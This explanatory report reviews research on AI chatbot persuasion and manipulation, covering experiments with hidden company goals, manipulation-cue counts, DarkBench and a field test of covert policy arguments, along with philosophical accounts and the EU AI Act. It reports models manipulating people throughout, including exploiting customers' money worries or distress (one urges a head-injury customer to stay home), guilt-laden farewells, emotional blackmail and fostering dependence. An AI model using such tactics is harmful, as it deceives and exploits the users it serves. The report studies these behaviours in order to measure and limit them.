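| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal plus cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
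| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
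| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy conversations, the model used cues more than three times as often when instructed to, yet it changed hardly any more minds. This is the main evidence that how often a model uses such cues is a poor guide to how well they work. The cues may still have had an effect, because about 70 per cent of replies contained none even when the model was told to manipulate, and the cues could have raised petition signing by up to about 5 points without the experiment detecting it.

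The petition results also partly repeat the belief results. Akbulut and colleagues offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion, and counted a signature only if the petition also matched the chatbot's goal. A chatbot that persuaded more people would therefore collect more signatures even if it didn't make supporters more willing to sign.

Health was the exception, as people who already leaned towards a supplement were less likely to strengthen that preference after talking to the goal-only chatbot than after reading the cards. One reason is that the health cards were unusually persuasive. They took the form of reviews from other users, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views. People also rated the goal-only chatbot lower for knowledge in the health task than in the policy task (2.78 against 4.32 on a five-point scale), and they found it more repetitive about health.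 The researchers suggest that safety training on medical topics may have made the chatbot stick rigidly to the information in its instructions.

Health was also the topic where instructions to manipulate made the most difference, raising the share of people who changed sides from 41 to 55 per cent. Manipulation may explain the increase, but people also found the chatbot with these instructions more knowledgeable and less repetitive, so it may have persuaded them by being better to talk to. Nobody counted the cues in these conversations, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

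Policy participants barely noticed the extra manipulation. They rated the goal-only chatbot and the more manipulative goal-plus-cues chatbot almost equally helpful (4.25 and 4.24), and the second only slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70).

Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure. In the policy and health tasks, for example, Indian participants strengthened their views less but were more willing to act. These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they may reflect how people in each country respond to these tasks in general rather than how easily a chatbot manipulates them.

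### Why guilt can look as if it backfires

In the DeepMind conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, perhaps only because the model used them mainly on people who resisted. For example, if guilt raised everyone's chance of changing their mind by 10 percentage points, but the chatbot used it mostly on stubborn people, conversations with guilt appeals could still show less belief change than those without.

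| Residents | Changed their mind: chatbot used guilt | Changed their mind: no guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 open-minded | 7 of 10 (70%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| 100 stubborn | 12 of 60 (20%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All 200 | 19 of 70 (27%) | 58 of 130 (45%) |

Guilt helped in both groups but looks harmful in the bottom row. Othering was associated with more belief change, but that could be because the model used it mainly on topics where people were easy to persuade.

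There is some evidence that models leave emotional pressure until late in a conversation. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 models advised simulated users in 1,000 scenarios, each with an objective hidden from the user. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent appeared mainly in the later turns of the four-turn conversations, after the models had tried to define the issue and supply information.

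The simulated users also responded differently from real people. They resisted less where models used more emotional blackmail, whereas DeepMind's participants changed less where the chatbot used guilt. The comparison is loose, because Yue and colleagues compared averages for each model and type of scenario, not individual conversations. GPT-4o also played the user and scored both the manipulation and the user's resistance, so the result may reflect GPT-4o's behaviour more than people's. Simulated users are useful for recording what a model will say, but much less useful for learning whether it sways people.

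### Taking the goal away

The 8.8 per cent figure is for a model with a hidden goal, which a chatbot giving ordinary advice doesn't have unless a company has set one.

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary use in simulated conversations where one version of the model was told only to help the user reach a decision. Cues appeared in 1.9 per cent of its replies. That figure may be too high, because the simulated rates for the other versions, 22.3 per cent with a goal and 64.5 per cent with instructions to manipulate, were both more than double the rates with real people. The judge's mistakes could also account for much of such a small figure. Casting doubt on the user's surroundings made up a larger share of the helpful model's cues than of the other versions' cues, and a sensible warning about an unreliable website could resemble it.

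*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of the assistants that companies put on their websites, compared the same models with and without a goal. The researchers asked 15 models to advise imaginary customers choosing between two options and noted which one each model preferred. They then gave each model the goal of getting the customer to choose the other one. The table shows how often replies steered customers towards that other option.

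| Instruction from the company | Nine open models | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-3.6-Flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | 12.2% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Goal | 54.1% | 66.9% | 88.0% | 2.1% |
| Goal, and keep it hidden | 26.2% | 28.2% | 49.4% | 1.4% |
| Goal, with points for success | 69.3% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 1.8% |

A model can steer a customer without manipulation by recommending something on its merits. To find manipulation, Jiang and colleagues looked for replies that used a customer's own difficulty as a reason to comply. They gave each model pairs of messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now."

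When given a plain goal and no suggestion that they should exploit anyone, the open models used a customer's circumstances to sway them more often if the customer was struggling. The goal increased the use of this tactic by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money worries than in the matched messages, and by 6.7 points more for customers in distress. In one case, Gemini-3.6-Flash was given the goal of keeping a customer with a head injury away from hospital. It told the anxious customer that feeling overwhelmed was a reason to rest at home and sleep it off.

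The tactics varied with the customer's weakness. Models mostly offered distressed customers emotional relief and told those short of money that the expense was a saving. When customers said they had nobody to talk to, models most often offered to be someone they could rely on. With customers who knew little about the subject, models used flattery, appeals to authority and claims about other people. GPT-4.1-mini, which would earn points for selling a used car without an independent check, wrote that "many customers in your situation skip the extra inspection".

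Models differed widely. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pursued the company's goal. GPT-5.4-mini pursued it in 31.3 per cent of replies, but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who weren't. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 8.8 per cent therefore can't be generalised to other chatbots. Jiang and colleagues used single replies to invented customers, so they measured the advice models give, not whether anyone would follow it.

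Yue and colleagues also found large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 out of 150 for manipulation, while GPT-5.4, which is about as capable, scored lower. The judge could read the models' private reasoning as well as their replies, so some of these points may be for plans that no user would have seen.

Instructions can also reduce manipulation. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points on a ten-point scale and its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41. Both scores rose when it was told to push for a particular outcome. GPT-5.4's simulated users were about equally resistant whatever instructions the model was given.

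### Prompts that invite bad behaviour

Some tests give the model no hidden goal but ask it questions designed to elicit bad behaviour. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer people against their own intentions. They put 660 such questions to 14 models and found dark patterns in 48 per cent of the answers. The rate for individual models ranged from 30 to 61 per cent.

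The average covers six very different behaviours:

| Behaviour | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| Trying to form a friendship that keeps the user coming back | 77% |
| Producing harmful content on request | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favouring its maker's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 13% |

Only some of these have much to do with persuasion, and none covers fear, guilt or pressure to conform. The attempts at friendship are the most relevant, because they resemble the way companion apps hold on to users who say goodbye. The rate ranged from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B. But people rarely ask a chatbot questions written to provoke this behaviour, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter it. All 14 models date from 2024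 or earlier.

A later benchmark with a similar name, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), measures how well models recognise manipulative text, not how often they write it. The models tested scored between 65.2 and 89.7 per cent and were consistently weak at spotting text that undermines a person's autonomy, which is another reason to be cautious about counts that rely on an AI judge.

### What models reach for when asked to persuade

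A plain request to change somebody's mind falls between ordinary help and deliberate manipulation. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, gave 12 models three versions of this request on topics such as abortion and the death penalty. One asked for emotional arguments, one for rational arguments, and a baseline simply for arguments. A computer program then counted words associated with particular feelings and kinds of thinking.

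The models used the fewest emotional words overall under the baseline request. But most models used more angry words than under either of the other requests, and more sad words than when asked to be rational. When asked for emotional arguments, the models used more anxious and sad words but fewer angry words than when asked for rational ones. Angry and sad words come up easily in discussions of the death penalty, so they may reflect the topic rather than an attempt to upset the reader.

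The emotional request also produced more words associated with reasoning and insight. This is another sign that feelings and arguments are hard to separate in practice, although word counts don't measure the quality of an argument. The emotional and rational requests described the reader's gender and personality, but the baseline didn't, which may explain some of the differences from the baseline.

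Four researchers checked 517 of the emotional and rational replies for six well-known principles of influence. Social proof, the suggestion that other people already agree, appeared in 59 per cent of them, and appeals to authority in 45.6 per cent. Social proof was more common in the emotional replies, but the models also used it often when asked to be rational.

In the DeepMind study, by contrast, pressure to conform was not among the most common cues. Different definitions explain at least part of the difference. A reply that cites a survey showing majority support uses social proof, but it doesn't press the reader to conform. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues also excluded the baseline replies from this count, so 59 per cent isn't the rate for a model choosing its own approach. The tactics partly reflect what the researchers asked for, as with the voter chatbots instructed to be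 polite and factual.

### Real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the largest study of real conversations in this report, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that the chatbot might weaken people's control over their own beliefs, values or actions, rather than for these tactics. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and evidence that such distortion had happened in 0.048 per cent.

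These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day the severe cases would number about 76,000. The rates can't be compared directly with DeepMind's 1.9 per cent, which is a share of replies and counts tactics whether or not anyone is at risk. A sycophantic chatbot could also distort someone's view of reality just by agreeing with it, without using fear, guilt or social pressure.

Developers could help by publishing how often their models use these tactics. Google reported earlier results from its manipulation experiments in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, which describes the model and its testing, but published the cue counts only in the later paper. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers add tests like theirs, with and without a company's goal, to their existing checks.

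The most direct measurement would be to look for the eight cues in a random sample of ordinary conversations, but the judge would have to be much more accurate. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulative and the judge wrongly flagged one in 100 of the others, about ten of every 11 flagged replies would be false alarms.

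## How strong the effects are outside paid experiments

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the most realistic test of chatbot persuasion described here, people used a chatbot fairly normally for eight weeks while it followed secret instructions to argue about one policy. Their views changed about a tenth as much as views did after a single openly persuasive conversation. This is good evidence that hidden political arguments have little effect in everyday use, but much weaker evidence about jokes, guilt or group pressure, which the researchers didn't test.

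### An assistant with a hidden opinion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was too blatant to miss. With the incident in mind, Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by being subtle.

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice chat like commercial ones. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip, to get used to it before any persuasion began. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

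The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- **Hidden argument (1,422 people).** The assistant had confidential instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone.
- **Ordinary assistant (1,106 people).** It had no such instructions.
- **Ordinary assistant, then one open conversation (632 people).** In the final survey, a chatbot openly argued against the person's view of UBI.

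The hidden instructions allowed the assistant one or two sentences about universal basic income (UBI), at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or poverty. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they chose the topics. The researchers thought UBI gave the assistant a good chance of swaying users because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it follows naturally from everyday talk about money and work.

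| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |
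| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The effect of the hidden arguments is hard to distinguish from zero. Its 95 per cent interval runs from just below 0 to 0.069 SD. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

### Too few mentions, or too weak?

After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-argument group had come across UBI, so the researchers put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned UBI in at least one conversation with 60 per cent of the group.

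Low exposure is therefore only part of the explanation. If the 60% of people who met the topic had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, and nobody else had moved, the group average would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD. The actual average was 0.034 SD, less than a sixth of that. If only the exposed people moved, they moved by an average of 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 SD.

Both calculations assume that the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never came across the topic. The first also assumes that those who did would have responded to an open conversation about as strongly as everyone else. This may be wrong, since people who often discuss jobs and money could have firmer views on UBI. Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation but counted people as exposed only if the assistant had argued its assigned side, not just mentioned the policy. Their estimate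 is 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The mentions were also short. If persuasion were proportional to word count, a 54-word mention would move someone by about a quarter of 0.36 SD, or 0.09 SD, which isn't far from the estimate for exposed people. But those who heard the assistant argue its side heard it in 2.7 conversations on average. If the effects had added up, these people should have moved by about 0.25 SD.

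The effects of repeated arguments evidently did not accumulate. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the assistant would get to make an argument. The third of users with the most predicted chances heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

Some of the gap is probably also due to the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight afterwards, whereas somebody in the hidden-argument group might have last heard about UBI a month before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those who heard it was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers did not randomise who had a recent opening, so this is only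 suggestive.

An earlier test on the same service supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD.

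Even with this cautious version, users were slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it than people who had an ordinary assistant (0.11 SD on each question). They still sent about as many messages as everyone else.

### What the field experiment leaves out

The assistant was instructed to argue for or against a policy, but not to be funny, make users feel guilty or say that other people agreed. The experiment therefore can't show whether two sentences meant to cause guilt would have persuaded users more than two sentences of argument. Emotional appeals might lose less of their effect when they are brief, since a single image can frighten someone. Users might also notice them more easily in a conversation about tax returns.

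The experiment also provides little evidence about companion chatbots. Participants had used the assistant for four weeks before the arguments began, mostly for practical tasks. The views of those who trusted it shifted by 0.060 SD and the views of those who didn't by 0.021 SD, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The most important limit concerns topics that users raise themselves, such as a divorce they discuss with a companion chatbot every evening or a purchase they want help with. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with about 22 per cent of those who used a search page that displayed sponsored products prominently. Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent again weakened persuasion, but here 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored product, nearly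 twice the share with the search page.

How often a chatbot has a chance to sway users' political views depends on how broadly one defines politics. Velez and colleagues cite a figure of 0.5 per cent for conversations with Claude, but this covers only elections and voting. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75 per cent. A company that wanted to push users generally leftwards or rightwards would therefore have far more chances than one promoting a single policy. It would also leave evidence in far more replies. Outside auditors could find that evidence by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly.

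### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign without a popular chatbot of its own has to persuade people to talk to one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of doing this. The estimate Simon cites comes from their work.

The researchers began with an experiment in which either a chatbot or a video of a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The researchers used the later figure, so they counted one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations. They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

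| Method | Cost of one conversation or viewing | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants from the survey company Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

The advertisement costs so much per voter because Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1 per cent of its effect would survive outside the experiment. People in an experiment watch a video with unusual care, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, and answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. The researchers used the lowest, which reduces a 5-point effect to 0.05 points. They made no such reduction for the chatbot.

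With the experts' median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter ($0.05 ÷ 0.007), far less than any of the chatbot methods. If conversations lost as much of their effect outside the laboratory, even the cheapest chatbot method would cost about $340. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot and describe the exercise as setting bounds. It shows only that chatbots could be cheaper than advertising if people who answer an advertisement are as persuadable as paid participants.

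The chatbot also reached few people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (fewer than one in 100) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and, on the same generous assumption, 57,000 votes.

Chatbots have since become better at persuading the people who talk to them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, models from 2025 raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. More persuasive chatbots lower the cost of each persuaded voter, but they still don't reach the 99 people in 100 who scroll past the invitation to chat.

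### Why an estimate can be too high or too low

The clearest reason to expect smaller effects in ordinary life is that people there aren't paid for their attention. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who had clicked on an advertisement. In their work on basic income, Velez and colleagues also saw larger effects among Prolific participants. Before launching their service, they tested its two models on Prolific, and one conversation moved opinions by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other. The open conversation with the service's own users moved opinions by 0.36 SD. The two tests differed in other ways, so the type of participant may explain only part of the gap.

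Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, which would make effects look too large. The best evidence suggests that this is rarely a serious problem. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people an experiment's hypothesis made no difference to the results.

Experiments can understate a chatbot's effects when participants guess what it is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 British participants, a chatbot persuaded people less when they had been told that it was trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning before the conversation offers some protection. Consent forms often contain a similar warning.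 Velez and colleagues, for example, told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, so users of a commercial chatbot with the same hidden instructions might be less wary.

People outside experiments might also be more wary. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, points out that people who meet a chatbot in a scientific study may assume it is neutral, but they might not assume that about a political party's chatbot.

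The effect of a single conversation could overstate or understate the effect of repeated contact. Companies can reach the same user hundreds of times, but repetition is very hard to study. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a short article or video clip from partisan media affected opinions for up to a week. It also concluded that detecting a cumulative effect from several exposures would require an unrealistic number of participants.

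Repetition can also put people off. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to follow each time and became more supportive of action, while those who distrusted it found them increasingly tiring and became less supportive. If the two groups had been the same size and their support had changed by the same amount, the average effect would have been zero.

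An average effect can hide a small susceptible group, or two groups that moved in opposite directions. In the field experiment, the estimated effect on the whole sample had a standard error of 0.018 SD. For a tenth of the sample, the standard error would be about three times as large, so the researchers would have a good chance of detecting an effect on that group only if it were at least about 0.16 SD. They would also need to know beforehand who was in the group.

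Results don't always carry over from one model to another, either. The instruction to supply information was the most persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found no overall advantage for it using the same wording. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Any ranking of tactics, including the one that puts facts first, may therefore depend on the model tested as well as on the people it tries to persuade.

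### What before-and-after ratings miss

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object more broadly to the usual method, which defines persuasion as the change in a rating over a few minutes. In the communication research they draw on, persuasion also includes what people do later, where they look for information and whether a new belief lasts. They add that an experimenter controls only the chatbot's instructions, not the conversation that follows.

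Wardle and colleagues draw their evidence from transcripts of a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories and, on average, succeeded. But some of those it failed to convince became angry, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Others thought the chatbot naive for believing official sources. These people lower the average effect only slightly, and the average doesn't show how they reacted. Wardle and colleagues suspect that some came away with a stronger belief in the conspiracy theories or a lasting distrust of chatbots.

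The transcripts can't show that this happened, because an angry reply doesn't measure what somebody believes a month later. The critique applies less to the experiments in earlier sections that followed people for weeks, and to the petition studies, which counted signatures. It is strongest for emotional and social tactics, where the same sentence might comfort one person and insult another. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to keep running randomised experiments but add interviews, repeated surveys and close reading of transcripts. Interviews could reveal why an appeal to guilt annoyed the resident in the school-road example, though only random assignment could show whether the appeal changed her mind.

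### A small effect on very many people

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people a message reaches usually matters more than how convincing it is. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but hardly any message is that much more persuasive than average. A weak argument from a very popular chatbot could therefore change more minds than a brilliant one that few people hear.

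Suppose ten million people will vote on a ballot measure, and half of them use the same chatbot, whose maker wants the measure to pass. Half of these users, 2.5 million people, oppose it, and the chatbot quietly argues with them for eight weeks. If it changes one vote in 100, as in the field experiment, 25,000 people switch from no to yes. The gap changes by 50,000 votes, or half a percentage point. That would reverse a defeat by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent, but not one by 51 to 49.

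The one-in-100 figure already allows for users who never meet the topic, so there is no need to discount it again for low exposure. But the example depends on several other assumptions:

- The effect is real. For the yes-or-no question, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.
- It is as large in a heated campaign as it was for basic income. Velez and colleagues expect it to be smaller, because people's views are firmer.
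- Users talk to the chatbot about suitable subjects as often as participants who were earning $4 a week and seeing prompts about the economy.
- A changed answer in a survey becomes a changed vote, and lasts until polling day.
- Nobody exposes the scheme, and no rival chatbot or campaign pushes equally hard the other way.

Opposing campaigns can cancel each other out in an election, but helping one person doesn't undo harm to another. If a chatbot with 100 million users talked one in 10,000 of them out of seeing a doctor they needed, 10,000 people would go without care, even if it had rightly sent many others to a clinic. None of the experiments described here is large enough to detect an effect that rare.

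## When such influence counts as manipulation, and what limits it

A joke about the queue at the school gate might help the resident see how little time the detour adds, or it might just make her feel silly for objecting. Fear and guilt can likewise draw attention to a real reason or take the place of one. Philosophers disagree about how to tell the difference, so the same reply from a chatbot can be manipulation on one theory and fair persuasion on another. EU law bans manipulative AI only when it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. In experiments, a short warning before a conversation made political persuasion less effective, but labelling a message as AI-written did not.

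### Three accounts of manipulation

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, shows how hard it is to turn this into a definition. If bypassing reason means influencing someone without any conscious thought, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, almost nothing a chatbot writes would count as manipulation, since the user has to read and understand it.

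Manipulation could also be defined as influencing people with anything other than reasons and evidence. Graphic warnings about smoking would then count, and so would asking people to imagine being treated the way they treat others. Philosophers could avoid this by treating suitable emotions as part of reason, but they would then have to say which emotions are suitable, which is roughly the same question as which influence is manipulative.

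Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, offers an answer based on ideals for three kinds of mental state:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to the decision.
- Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

Manipulation is then the attempt to push someone away from one of these ideals, into what philosophers call a faulty mental state. In one of Noggle's examples, a couple is deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and the man reminds his partner that she may lose her job. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but he is using it to get his way on an unrelated decision.

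Whether influence counts as manipulation here depends on what the influencer believes. People who stir up a fear they sincerely think is justified aren't manipulating anyone, even if they are wrong, just as people who repeat a falsehood they believe aren't lying. Noggle therefore accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator, and condemns the racism instead.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that influence is manipulative when it is hidden. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take this into account and make up their own minds. In their example, someone loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who openly put martinis in front of her are tempting her, not manipulating her. Other friends, who secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, are manipulating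 her, even though they help her do what she thinks best.

### Three test cases

The table applies these accounts to three things a chatbot might say: an accurate description of a recent collision at the school gate, no more frightening than the danger warrants; a companion app's reply to a user who says goodbye; and a true statement about the neighbours.

| Is it manipulation if it... | Fitting appeal to fear | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | "Most people on your street back the closure" |
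|---|---|---|---|
| bypasses reason? | Only if every appeal to feeling counts | Only if every appeal to feeling counts | No, if she treats it as evidence |
| aims at a faulty mental state? | No | Yes, if the influencer thinks guilt is unwarranted | Only if the influencer wants it to matter more than it should |
| is a hidden influence? | Only if the chatbot hides its aim | Not if she sees what it is doing and why | Only if the chatbot hides its aim |

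Noggle's account best explains why an appeal to fear can be fair. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. The description works partly through emotion, but it makes the listener's feelings fit the facts better. By the same reasoning, a chatbot may frighten the resident about as much as the danger at the gate justifies.

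Susser and colleagues would judge this by whether she understands why she is hearing about the collision. They don't object to graphic warnings on cigarette packets, because smokers can tell that health officials want to put them off smoking. They would object if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead. On this view, a chatbot that states only accurate facts can still manipulate people if it hides its instructions to change their minds. That would apply to the fact-giving chatbots in the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

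The guilty goodbye is the hardest case for the hidden-influence account, because many people would call it manipulative even though the appeal to guilt is open. Susser and colleagues accept that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation. If the target can't resist it, they call it coercion, and if she can resist but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. The message could still count as manipulation on their account if she doesn't realise that the company profits from keeping her in the chat.

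Some philosophers think pressure short of force counts as manipulation, as when a doctor makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover such cases by arguing that pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. A user who thinks she should go to bed but stays to comfort the chatbot fits this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether the argument works for pressure in general.

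Even a true statement about the majority can be manipulative. A Minnesota campaign told citizens that 90 per cent of them pay their taxes. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative because the campaign's purpose may have been hidden. On Noggle's account, the chatbot is giving advice if it mentions the neighbours because their experience of the detour is useful evidence. It is manipulating the resident if the point is to make her dread their disapproval and its designer thinks such dread shouldn't affect her decision.

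### When nobody intended it

Both Noggle's 1996 account and the hidden-influence account require intent, which makes them hard to apply to software. If a company lets a program test different farewells and adopt whichever one keeps users in the chat longest, the program may end up using one that makes users feel guilty, even though nobody at the company chose it. It is unclear whether the program can intend anything.

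Philosophers could drop the requirement for intent, or say that software can do something like manipulation without literally manipulating. They could also look for carelessness, as Michael Klenk does. He argues that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people real reasons. This fits a company that measures only how long users stay. It may also fit a developer whose model appeals to users' fear and guilt to reach a goal without being told to.

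### Proving the attempt or the harm

Akbulut and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm affects what an investigator would have to prove. Process harm is the wrong of trying to bypass someone's judgement, so the main evidence is the chatbot's messages and instructions. The investigator may also need outside facts, because "You have to decide tonight" is false urgency if the consultation lasts another month and useful information if it ends at midnight.

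To prove outcome harm, an investigator must also show that the chatbot changed what someone believed or did, and that this left them worse off. An experiment with a control group can show that a chatbot increased the share of people making a bad choice, but not which of them would have made it anyway. A legitimate argument in the same conversation may also have caused the change. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call the change they measured "persuasive efficacy", not manipulative efficacy.

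The accounts differ on whether a failed attempt counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues compare manipulation to deception, which succeeds only if somebody comes to hold a false belief. A lie, by contrast, is still a lie if nobody believes it. They therefore use "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. For Noggle, the attempt is enough. If a user ignores a chatbot's hidden sales pitch, the chatbot's makers have still acted manipulatively on Noggle's account, but on Susser and colleagues' account nobody has been manipulated.

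The choice of standard also matters when manipulation does some good. If a chatbot gets a smoker to quit by making him feel far guiltier than he should, there may be no outcome harm, because he is better off. Many philosophers would still say that honest persuasion would have been preferable. However, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation isn't typically bad, because mild forms of it help people get along.

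*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, or in control of their own decisions. If so, critics who say that a technology reduces autonomy need evidence of that loss as well as of manipulation.

### What EU law bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans selling, supplying or using AI systems for certain purposes. The current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes manipulation illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if all of these conditions hold:

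- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its objective or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
- It does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- It thereby causes them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them, another person or a group.

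A farewell that makes someone feel guilty and keeps them chatting for another 40 seconds is unlikely to meet the last condition, but a chatbot that misled someone into refusing urgent medical treatment could. In cases between these, it is hard for regulators to prove what the person would otherwise have decided, although they can act on likely harm without waiting for actual harm.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban requires distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique. A customer in serious debt seems to fit this wording more easily than a user who is simply lonely.

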